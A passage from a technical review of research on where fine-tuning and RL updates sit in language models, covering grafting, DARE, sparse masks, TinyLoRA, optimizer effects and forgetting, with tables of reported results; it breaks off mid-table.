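All the results so far come from models trained with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, they found no small graft that performed well on either of the two tasks they tried, SST-2 and QNLI. Small grafts worked again when they added an L1 penalty to training, which grows with the total distance the weights move.

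They don't explain the difference, but the formulas for SGD and Adam suggest a reason. Suppose that one weight has a gradient of 100 and 9,999 others have a gradient of 1. For a small step, each weight lowers the loss by roughly its gradient times the distance it moves. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the first weight contributes 100 × 100 = 10,000 units and the others contribute 9,999 units between them. A mask that keeps only the first weight would therefore preserve about half of the loss reduction. Adam moves all the weights about equally far, so the first weight contributes 100 units against 9,999, and the same mask would preserve only about 1%.

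An L1 penalty counteracts Adam's tendency to spread small movements across the network. The penalty grows at the same constant rate with each weight's distance from its starting value, so a weight stays away from that value only if the move lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. Most of the small movements don't lower the loss enough.

Adam is the standard optimizer for language models, so a result found only with SGD can't support a general claim that SFT stores a skill in a few thousand weights. Where the skill can be found depends partly on the optimizer, even if the data, the loss and the final accuracy are the same. The AdamW result is also limited, because it covers only one small model and the search may have missed a sparse graft.

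### Models that learned several tasks

The AdamW result did not hold when Panigrahi and colleagues trained one RoBERTa-base model on eight tasks at once and then searched for a separate mask for each task. The searches worked after SGD and also after AdamW without any penalty. They speculate that having to do well on many tasks pushes a model to keep the skills separate. However, these searches started from an empty mask rather than from the weights that had changed most, so the number of tasks wasn't the only difference from the earlier AdamW runs.

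The masks for different tasks had almost no weights in common. This isn't strong evidence for separate skills, because even two random masks of 5,000 weights out of 85 million would share less than one weight on average. The overlap also depends on the search, and was larger when all the searches began from the same set of most-moved weights.

Similar tasks, such as two kinds of sentiment analysis, shared more weights than unrelated ones, and each graft helped only its own task and a few related ones. For the paraphrase tasks MRPC and QQP, the MRPC mask helped with QQP, but the QQP mask didn't help with MRPC. Combining the masks for a group of tasks gave a model that kept about 70% of the accuracy gains on those tasks and little of the gains on unrelated ones.

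He and colleagues used a similar search to merge models that had each learned a different task. They drop the starting mask and add a penalty that keeps the mask small:

minimize: task loss of (θ₀ + σ(s) · (θ₁ − θ₀)) + λ · (sum of all σ(s))

Rounding each σ(s) to 0 or 1 at the end gives the final mask. Masks with 1% of the weights recovered about 99% of the fine-tuned performance, and for most pairs of tasks the masks had a Jaccard index below 5%. Two random 1% masks would have an index of about 0.5%, so an index below 5% can still be far above chance. The masks for the four sentiment tasks overlapped by more than 10%, and their updates pointed in almost the same direction within the shared weights.

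He and colleagues also tried this on GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, and concluded that tiny regions hold skills even for complex generative tasks. Their results only weakly support this. They merged three models and scored the result on three multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, the fine-tuned model got 27.3% and the merged model 24.7%, while guessing would get 25%. On TruthfulQA, the score fell from 48.8% to 38.8%. The merged model kept nearly all of the fine-tuned model's score only on ARC, a set of science questions, where it got 46.7% against 47.2%.

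### Dropping most of an update at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested much larger models and chose at random which changes to keep, instead of searching for a mask. Their method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each entry of the weight update to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, about a tenth of the changes remain, and each becomes ten times as large.

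The method works because each output of a layer is a sum of many small contributions. Suppose that 1,000 weight changes each add 0.001 to some output, for a total of 1. After 90% of them are gone, about 100 remain and each adds 0.01, so the total is still about 1. The exact total depends on chance, and its variance is

variance = p/(1 − p) · (sum of the squared contributions)

Here the typical error is about 0.09. It rises to 0.31 if p is 0.99, because p/(1 − p) increases from 9 to 99. But if the same total came from 100,000 changes of 0.00001 each, the error at p = 0.99 would be only 0.03. An update made of many tiny contributions can therefore lose a larger share of its entries before the output gets worse.

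Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the changes from models of many sizes with little loss of performance. When they removed 99%, a mathematics model with 70 billion weights still did well, but versions with 7 billion and 13 billion failed. Even 1% of 70 billion is 700 million weights, far more than the few thousand in a graft. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured the failure in three mathematics models with 7 billion weights, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They also tried choosing the rescaling factor by testing values on a validation set instead of using 1/(1 − p).

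| Model | Full update | 95% dropped | 99% dropped | 99% dropped, tuned rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5% | 58.2% | 0% | 34.9% |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9% | 47.1% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Abel-7B | 58.3% | 37.3% | 0% | 20.2% |

The best factors were smaller than 1/(1 − p). A smaller factor makes the average output too low but reduces the random error, and when p is 99%, the random error is the bigger problem.

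Some rescaling is still essential. Yu and colleagues compared WizardMath-7B's internal representations before and after dropping 90% of the changes. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 with rescaling and fell to about 0.68 without it. So 10% of the update is enough only if the remaining changes are multiplied by ten. Grafting doesn't rescale, since it copies each fine-tuned value exactly.

Keeping the largest changes usually did worse than keeping random ones. Rescaling the largest changes didn't help, and at a drop rate of 70% it cut a 7-billion-weight model's GSM8K score from 46.7% to 0.4%. The largest changes presumably already make up most of the total change, so enlarging them overshoots.

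Random dropping also fails when the update is large. Most SFT changes in the models Yu and colleagues studied were smaller than 0.002. The exception was WizardCoder-Python-13B when they measured its changes from Llama 2. Many of these exceeded 0.01 because its developers had started from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code. Randomly dropping only 10% of the changes from Llama 2 lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero. Deng and colleagues tested a mathematics model whose average change was 0.017. Its GSM8K score fell from 64.5% to 51.0% with 10% of the changes dropped at random, and to zero with 30% dropped. When they instead ranked each change by its size times the size of the input it usually receives and dropped the lowest 30%, the model scored 62.5%.

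### Redundant updates and localized skills

DARE and grafting support different conclusions, although they are often cited together as evidence that SFT needs few of its changes. DARE suggests that the update is redundant, if almost any random tenth of it is enough to recover the skill. If a chosen 0.01% works and a random 0.01% doesn't, as in grafting, the skill is localized, at least in the sense that the chosen part is sufficient.

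A penalty during training can make an update more redundant or more localized without changing the task, which is another reason not to treat either as a fixed property of SFT. Deng and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the distance each weight moves. Moving one weight by 10 adds 100 to the penalty, but moving ten weights by 1 adds only 10, so the penalty encourages many small changes. With a random 99% of its update removed, a BERT model trained this way still scored 88.2% on SST-2, compared with 51.0% without the penalty. An L1 penalty is the same in both cases, so it doesn't discourage a few large changes. Deng and colleagues used it when keeping the largest changes instead of random ones, and it improved that method too. The same kind of penalty brought back sparse grafts after AdamW.

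More recent work has mostly found redundancy. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT still works when random parts of the update are dropped. It also found no notable difference in performance between random dropping and dropping the weights that RL had changed most. If SFT had depended on the weights that matter most to RL, the second kind of dropping should have hurt performance more. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found redundant changes in every layer of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The first 16 of its 32 layers each hold between 3.1% and 3.8% of these changes, compared with 3.1% per layer if the changes were spread evenly.

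Larger models also seem to tolerate losing more of the update when researchers remove whole directions instead of single weights. *Diffract* (2026) tested this on updates from continued pretraining, a longer stage of training on text from one field, by removing the smallest singular values of each update matrix and measuring the model's score on GSM8K. Removing half of the singular values caused no measurable drop in a model with 7 billion weights, and neither did removing 70% in a model with 13 billion. In a model with 1 billion weights, removing 30% lowered the score by about a tenth. This matches the pattern in DARE, although continued pretraining isn't SFT and the smallest singular values are by design the least important part of an update.

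None of these large-model results repeats the original grafting test. They show that big updates contain a lot of redundancy, but not that a few thousand exact fine-tuned values would restore a skill in a model with tens of billions of weights.

### Whether the search for a mask teaches the task

Grafting doesn't retrain any weights, but it does use the task's training examples to choose which weights to copy. This selection is itself a form of training, and it can teach a model a new task even without fine-tuned values. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Deletion Tuning, which learns a mask that sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest at their pretrained values.

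In the largest models Lu and colleagues tried, deleting fewer than 0.05% of the weights matched ordinary fine-tuning. A Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 12.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, before training. It scored 21.2% after full SFT and 22.3% after Deletion Tuning. Deletion Tuning with RL raised the GSM8K score of a model with 8 billion weights from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full RL. The method did less well in some smaller models. To check that the learning mattered, they also deleted weights using a standard pruning rule without training on the task, and the scores stayed within 2.4 points of the original. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that models that had already finished fine-tuning improved further when a learned mask removed some of their weights.

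A graft could therefore succeed partly because the search itself added some of the skill, and not only because the copied values contained it. The AdamW result is evidence that the search does not account for all of the success. The same procedure, using the same examples and a model that had learned the task, found no good sparse graft. If the search could produce the skill on its own, it should have succeeded there too. Panigrahi and colleagues also ran the search for only 100 steps, compared with 400 for Deletion Tuning under SFT.

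The grafted models' answers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On QNLI, the grafted and fully fine-tuned models gave the same answer 88.9% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, two models with these accuracies would agree about 76% of the time. But any two models tend to fail on the same hard examples, so some of the extra agreement would appear even if the grafted model had learned to do the task differently.

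A more direct test would be to keep the size of every change in the update, randomize its sign, and run the same search. If the grafts still worked, the search would be creating the skill; otherwise, the fine-tuned values would be supplying it.

### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Grafting tests whether a set of changes is sufficient, by adding them to the original model. To test whether they are necessary, a researcher would start from the fine-tuned model, reset those weights to their original values and leave every other change in place:

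reset weights = θ₁ − γ · (θ₁ − θ₀)

If the skill disappears, it depended on those changes, and if it remains, the rest of the update was enough. A set can pass the first test and fail the second, and an example with made-up numbers shows how this is consistent with a dense update.

Suppose that SFT changes a million weights and that the model answers correctly when the changes add at least 0.5 to some score. A hundred of the changes add 0.01 each, for a total of 1. The other 999,900 add 0.000001 each, which also comes to about 1. The full update adds 2, and all of the following are true of it:

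- The update is completely dense, since every weight changed.
- Any 50 of the hundred strong changes are sufficient, because they add 0.5. That is 0.005% of the update.
- There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose those 50, so no single mask is *the* location of the skill.
- Even all hundred strong changes together aren't necessary. Resetting them leaves a total of about 1, twice what the model needs.
- Dropping a random 90% of the update and rescaling the rest gives about 2, with a typical error of 0.3, so the skill almost always survives.

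A search that rewards small masks would return one of the sets of 50 without showing that the others exist. The starting mask and the number of steps would influence which set it found.

The measured results have the same features as this example, although the effects of weight changes don't simply add up in real networks. Grafting experiments can't show how many real updates resemble it. On SST-2, the Fisher mask did nearly as well as the learned one while sharing only about a sixth of its weights, so the learned mask wasn't unique. The DARE results show that many large models keep a skill after losing most of any particular small set of changes, provided that the remaining changes are scaled up to compensate.

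SFT can change many weights that the skill doesn't need because Adam moves nearly every weight that receives a gradient, whether or not the movement helps much. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) gives a more specific explanation. In its mathematical model, only a few changes link an input to the desired output. Most of the others cancel interference between features on the training examples or drift in directions that the training data doesn't constrain. If this is right, many of the changes outside a sparse graft mainly clean up side effects during training, and a count of changed weights still includes them.

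## Reinforcement learning restricted to a few parameters

Researchers studying RL have mostly restricted what a model can change and then trained it, rather than grafting finished changes into the original model without further training. In one experiment, a model learned to solve more school-level maths problems when RL adjusted only 13 parameters. But a model that learns by adjusting few parameters doesn't necessarily store what it learned in a few weights, and those 13 parameters changed matrices throughout the network.

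### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues ran ordinary RL and recorded which weights had changed by the end. They then repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data, settings and number of updates, but set the gradient to zero at every step for the weights that had not changed. They did this for DPO on the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model and for PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

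With a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights from the restricted DPO run matched those from the full run, and 90.5% matched for PRIME. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched for both algorithms. The restricted models also scored at least as well as the full ones on every test.

| Method | Test | All weights trained | Only the changed weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | LSAT, analytical reasoning | 21.3% | 24.8% |
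| DPO | LSAT, logical reasoning | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| DPO | LogiQA (logic questions) | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| DPO | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| DPO | MMLU-Pro, maths | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| DPO | Average of the five | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| PRIME | MATH500 | 69.8% | 72.2% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training only the weights that reinforcement learning changes gives nearly the same model as training all of them. This would go further than the earlier lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone.

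Much of the agreement between the weights follows from the choice of mask. Every weight outside the mask ended the full run at its starting value, to within the tolerance, and the second run froze it at that value, so the two runs had to agree on it. The paper doesn't give the size of the two masks. If they covered the same share of weights as changed in the public models, 18.6% for Tulu 3 8B (DPO) and 23.0% for PRIME, then at least 81.4% of the weights matched automatically for DPO and 77.0% for PRIME. Inside the masks, about 68% would have matched for DPO and 59% for PRIME.

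Even the agreement inside the masks is partly expected. The network computes with bfloat16 values, so freezing a weight whose bfloat16 value never changes during training has no effect on the model's answers. Most of PRIME's weights kept their original values at every saved checkpoint, so two runs on the same data should stay close until small differences build up. These differences could come from weights that changed and then changed back, from gradient clipping, or, in PRIME, from the random sampling of answers.

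The 100% figure means more for large weights than for small ones. Above about 0.016, neighbouring bfloat16 values are at least 0.000122 apart, so two weights within 0.0001 of each other must be equal. But RL may have moved many smaller weights by less than 0.0001, in which case they would have passed the same test before training. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how many of the untrained model's weights would pass.

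The higher scores don't show that freezing weights helps. The gain on MATH500 is 12 problems out of 500, or 2.4 percentage points, and the sampling error of a score near 70% is about 2 points. If the two models are almost identical, chance is the likelier explanation. The training loss for DPO was also consistently lower in the restricted run. The choice of test questions can't explain that difference, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

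A random mask of the same size would test the two parts of the conjecture separately. If it contained 18.6% of the weights, about 15% of the model's weights would have changed in the full run but stayed frozen in the restricted one, so the two models could agree on at most about 85% of their weights. Their scores might still be similar, since *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* found that RL on a random 1% or less of the weights roughly matched full RL. If so, the full run's mask would be needed to reproduce its weights but not to learn the task.

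Small weights change their bfloat16 values most easily, so a stricter control would also draw the same number of weights from each matrix and each size range. Mukherjee and colleagues trained neither kind of control.

### Choosing the mask before training

Zhu and colleagues chose masks from the original weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before any RL, which avoided the problem of hindsight. One mask contained the top half of the weights by principal-weight score (the size of their entries in a low-rank approximation), and another contained the other half. They also tried a mask of the smallest weights, a mask of the non-principal and smallest weights combined, and a random mask with as many weights in each layer as the combined one. They trained the model on maths with each mask and averaged its accuracy on MATH500 and three sets of competition problems.

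| Weights trained | Share of weights | Accuracy after 320 steps | Accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Smallest | 58.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or smallest | 74.0% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

(The shares leave out the embeddings and the output head. Three of the averages at 500 steps, as printed in the paper, are 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than the individual scores imply.)

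Training only the principal weights gave the lowest accuracy after both 320 and 500 steps. Training with the combined mask came within 1.2 points of full training after 320 steps and 0.2 points after 500. Its KL divergence from the original model also stayed closest to that of full training, while the principal-only run's KL divergence grew most slowly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL can skip the large principal weights, and that developers can find the useful weights without a trial run.

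The comparison with the random mask supports this conclusion only modestly. The combined mask scored 0.9 points higher after 320 steps and 1.5 points higher after 500, but nearly all of the later difference comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the combined mask scored 40.3% and the random mask 34.7%. Both masks scored 84.1% on MATH500, and the random mask scored slightly higher on AMC 2023, another competition. The paper does not report the spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

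The natural comparison for the principal-only run would be a random mask with half the weights, but none was tested. The next best comparison is the non-principal half, which did about 1.5 points better than the principal half at both lengths.

Rounding could also produce this difference, since principal weights tend to be large. If the gradients were pure noise, about 92% of weights near 0.001 would end the 320-step run with a new bfloat16 value, compared with about 9% of weights near 0.02. A run that trains mostly large weights would therefore change fewer of them and have less effect on the model's answers, whether or not those weights are principal. Repeating the runs in 32-bit precision would separate the two explanations.

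### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts training in another way. Developers freeze all the original weights and add a trainable correction to each matrix:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The correction has rank r, and the constant α sets its scale. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,192 trainable numbers. Multiplying B by A still produces a change at all 16.8 million positions.

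RL seems to need very little of this capacity. *Tina* (2025) applied LoRA during RL to the same 1.5-billion-weight model that Zhu and colleagues used, to test whether such small updates could give strong reasoning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report led by John Schulman, found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning in RL even at small ranks. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as holding down to rank 1. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) that rank 1 still leaves about 3 million trainable parameters in a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

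Thinking Machines expected RL to need little capacity because it receives little information. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is, whereas in SFT the model learns to imitate every token of the example.

Zhu and colleagues think that LoRA works in RL because small corrections can avoid the main singular directions of a matrix. They tested this with PiSSA, a variant that starts B and A from those main directions, so training acts on them from the first step. They compared it with ordinary LoRA on the 1.5-billion-weight model, at ranks 8, 32 and 64 and three learning rates, and on a 3-billion-weight Llama model at rank 64. After 200 steps, PiSSA showed no clear advantage on either model. At the higher learning rates, it often collapsed earlier than LoRA.

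Step size might also explain the collapse. LoRA normally starts B at zero, so at first a change to A has no effect on the product BA. PiSSA starts with larger values in both matrices, so the same learning rate can move the full matrix much further. A fairer test would use learning rates that move the full weights the same distance under both methods. Zhu and colleagues also didn't run PiSSA with SFT, so the experiment can't show that RL and SFT respond differently to it.

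### Learning with thirteen trainable numbers

Morris and colleagues wanted to go below the minimum size of LoRA. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the r largest singular directions of each matrix, collected in U, Σ and V, and writes the correction as

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is a small, fixed random matrix, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Several matrices in the network can share the same numbers, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, so one number per matrix gives 196 parameters. If about 15 matrices share each number, the total falls to 13.

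They trained this model on GSM8K with GRPO and SFT. They tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best, averaging over three random seeds.

| Trainable numbers | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trainable parameters to match RL, and worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the information in the training signal. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, and RL made three passes over them, sampling four answers per problem each time, which gave 90,000 rewards. At one bit per reward, that is at most about 11 kilobytes. As the model keeps sampling new answers, features that affect the reward build up a consistent signal, while the signal from other features cancels out. SFT has no reward to show which features matter, so it also has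 to fit irrelevant details of the example answers.

The size of RL's advantage depends on an uncertain baseline. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but one of its tables lists 88.2% for the same model on the same benchmark. Measured against 88.2%, training 13 parameters with RL adds about 3 points instead of 15, and training the same number with SFT makes the model worse. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If it comes from how the researchers prompted the model or scored its answers, some of the gain from 76% may reflect learning the expected format.

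The RL and SFT runs differed in the source of the answers as well as the loss, since RL used the model's own answers and SFT used those in the dataset. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's outputs might behave differently. Training the same 13 parameters with SFT on the model's own correct answers would test this.

They tested only RL on a broader set of six maths benchmarks, most of them harder. The table gives average accuracy, with the number of trainable parameters in brackets.

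| Model | Untrained | Fewest numbers tried | One number per matrix | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% (16) | 45.0% (252) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% (13) | 53.2% (196) | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% (196) | 43.7% (196) | 59.5% |

With 196 numbers, the 7B instruction-tuned model made 87% of the gain from full training, but the maths model made only 29%. With twice as many numbers, the maths model made 70%. How many parameters RL needs therefore depends heavily on the starting model, even when the size and the task are the same. (The scores for untrained models and for full training come from an earlier paper, so small differences from them may reflect the set-up.)

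Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already have the knowledge to solve the problems and mainly need to change their style, for instance by writing longer answers. Changing a few parameters might be enough to strengthen a habit the model already has. All their experiments are in maths, and they don't claim the result extends to other fields.

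TinyLoRA's corrections act entirely within the main singular directions, and in the main experiments Morris and colleagues used only the top two in each matrix. These results show that RL can learn from changes to the main directions alone, so it does not have to avoid them, although it may usually make most of its changes elsewhere.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees about how well a trained model will do on new problems. The guarantees are tighter when the update takes few bits to describe, because the model can't memorize many training problems through such a small update.

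### Replacing Adam with SGD

Very sparse updates can also appear when every weight is free to train. In *Do We Need Adam?*, a follow-up to their 2025 paper, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran RL with plain SGD instead of AdamW. They used GRPO to train on maths for 270 steps, and also to train the smaller model on a set of synthetic tasks called RLVE for 500 steps. The accuracies are averages over six benchmarks in maths and science.

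| Model and training tasks | Unchanged, AdamW | Unchanged, SGD | Accuracy, AdamW | Accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 91.30% | 99.99% | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 91.09% | 99.94% | 58.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLVE | 86.69% | 99.84% | 57.1% | 56.5% |

SGD and AdamW performed about equally well, but SGD changed far fewer weights. The pattern was the same with PPO, where SGD left more than 99.9% of weights unchanged, compared with 88% to 89% for AdamW. The comparison may slightly favour SGD, because the researchers tried five learning rates for it on the maths task and used a fixed rate for AdamW.

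The difference comes mostly from how Adam rescales each weight's step. SGD with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients, left 99.99% of the larger model's weights unchanged. RMSProp, which rescales the steps but has no momentum, left 86.5% unchanged.

SGD's learning rate here is 0.1, compared with 0.000001 for AdamW, but SGD still takes smaller steps. In a GRPO run on code, AdamW's rescaling was equivalent to multiplying most gradients by between 1 and 10. SGD multiplies them all by 0.1, so it would move a typical weight between a tenth and a hundredth as far. If AdamW's step is 0.000001, SGD's is at most about 0.0000001. Even 270 such steps in the same direction would move a weight by only 0.000027, less than half the change required to alter the bfloat16 value of a weight of 0.02. Most of the visible changes must therefore be in weights that are small or have unusually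 large gradients.

The true share of weights changed could be much higher than 0.01%. *Do We Need Adam?* uses the absolute rule, which misses many changes to small weights, and these are the weights that SGD's small steps can most easily change. The missed changes still influence the model's answers, so they may contribute to its performance. A bit-by-bit comparison would show how many there are.

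The paper compares RL with SFT only indirectly, through the state of AdamW at step 50 of two runs on code with the same learning rate. The standard deviation across weights of √v, which AdamW uses to rescale each step, was 22 times as large in SFT as in RL, so the rescaling probably matters more in SFT. The latest gradient was also almost parallel to the average of the earlier ones in SFT (cosine similarity 0.997), but almost perpendicular to it in RL (−0.007).

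The second measurement supports the idea that SFT's steps add up while RL's tend to cancel. But it comes from one step of each run, and 0.997 is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches, so the measurement needs repeating. The researchers didn't run SFT with SGD, so they can't say whether its updates would be as sparse or its performance as good.

### Changing, training and copying

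Three different claims can sound alike when researchers say that RL needs only a few parameters:

- Few weights visibly change. To check this, researchers compare two saved models.
- Few trainable parameters suffice. To check this, they restrict a new training run and see whether the model still learns.
- A few changes copied from a finished model suffice. To check this, they put those changes into the original model without any retraining.

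Only the last of these is grafting, and either of the other two can be true without the other. For example, TinyLoRA trained only 13 numbers but applied a correction to every position in the matrices it adapted, although rounding may have erased some of those changes. SGD could have changed any weight in the model but visibly changed very few.

Copying every weight that RL changed into the original model reproduces the trained model exactly, because the two don't differ anywhere else. If RL changed 20% of the weights, grafting that 20% must work. A grafting test is informative only when it copies far fewer weights than training changed. Panigrahi and colleagues ran such a test after SFT and restored a skill by copying at most 0.01% of the weights.

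None of these RL studies tests whether a subset of the finished weight changes would be enough on its own. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest in 2025, but they retrained the selected weights from the start instead of copying their finished values. Their success therefore shows only that those weights can learn the task while the others are frozen.

An easy first test would be to copy only the weights that moved by more than 0.00001 from an SGD model into the original model and see whether it gains the skill. If it did, the reported 0.01% to 0.16% of the weights would be enough; otherwise, the smaller changes left out of that count would matter too.

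For models trained with Adam, researchers could search for a small mask in the RL update and in an SFT update from the same starting model, with random masks as a control. They would need to copy the same number of weights from each update. If RL changed 20% of the weights and SFT changed nearly all of them, copying 1% of the changed weights from each update would copy about five times as many from SFT.

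## Forgetting and its relation to update sparsity

A model fine-tuned on a new task often gets worse at things it could already do. Several groups have found that RL causes less of this forgetting than SFT. Experiments suggest that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's answers, which in turn depends on the source of the training answers and on the learning rate. RL also tends to change fewer stored weights, and *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026), a paper on robot models, connects the two findings by crediting sparse updates with protecting a model's earlier abilities. The experiments give this explanation little support.

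### Comparing methods that learned equally well

A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a fair comparison must account for how much each method learned. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-weight language model, on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-weight model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator. They measured forgetting in the language models on six older benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

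The experiments covered dozens of models trained with different settings. The comparison uses each method's best trade-offs, meaning the models that no other model from the same method beat on both the new task and the old ones. As new-task scores rose, old-task scores stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. With SFT on maths, even a small gain came with a sharp loss, while on chemistry and tool use the loss became steep only near the highest new-task scores. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights.

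The low learning rate usually used in RL doesn't explain this result, because the range used for SFT (0.00001 to 0.00009) overlapped with the range for RL (0.00001 to 0.00005). But SFT used answers written by other models, DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry, while in RL the model wrote its own.

A model's benchmark score can drop for superficial reasons, such as learning an answer format that the benchmark marks as wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared how the models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a measure that equals 1 when two models place the same paragraphs close together. An RL model scored 0.94 against the original model, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

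### What predicts forgetting

"RL's Razor" uses a small task called ParityMNIST to study what forgetting depends on, because the question required far more runs than are practical with a language model. A network with about half a million weights sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit with the same parity. For an 8, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network was first trained on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned on digits alone. Forgetting was measured as the accuracy it lost on clothing.

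The RL reward accepted any correct label. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. Each method yielded about 500 models, including mid-training checkpoints.

They then tested which measure of change best predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for, so a perfect predictor would have an R² of 1.

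| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Largest singular value of the weight update (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Sum of the absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |
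| Sparsity of the update | not applicable |
| Rank of the update | not applicable |

The KL divergence here compares outputs on the new task only, so developers can measure it without knowing which old tasks to check. The two SFT labelings gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results fell on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence.

Sparsity has no score as a predictor of forgetting, probably because it didn't vary. The updates in 32-bit training weren't sparse for any model, so sparsity couldn't predict differences in forgetting between models. The same applies to rank, since every method produced full-rank updates.

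KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

To test whether moving the outputs causes forgetting or is only correlated with it, the researchers also changed the training labels. For each image, they calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the network's original outputs. For example, if 4 and 6 were both correct and the network originally gave them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it would see the label 4 three times as often as 6. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. Therefore, at least in this small network, training on fixed data can preserve old skills if the answers are close to the model's original outputs.

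### Fresh answers or negative examples

Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with four methods to find out whether RL forgets less because it uses newly sampled answers or because it uses negative examples.

| Method | On-policy? | Pushes wrong answers down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

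The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the original model. So in this test, fresh answers reduced forgetting and negative examples did not. SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, so they may have been mistakes the trained model would rarely make. But 1–0 Reinforce shows that RL can work without any negative examples.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained on instruction following, on the general-knowledge test MMLU and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They also ran REINFORCE, a simpler RL method that doesn't compare different answers to the same prompt. Each cell in this table gives the change in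 percentage points on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
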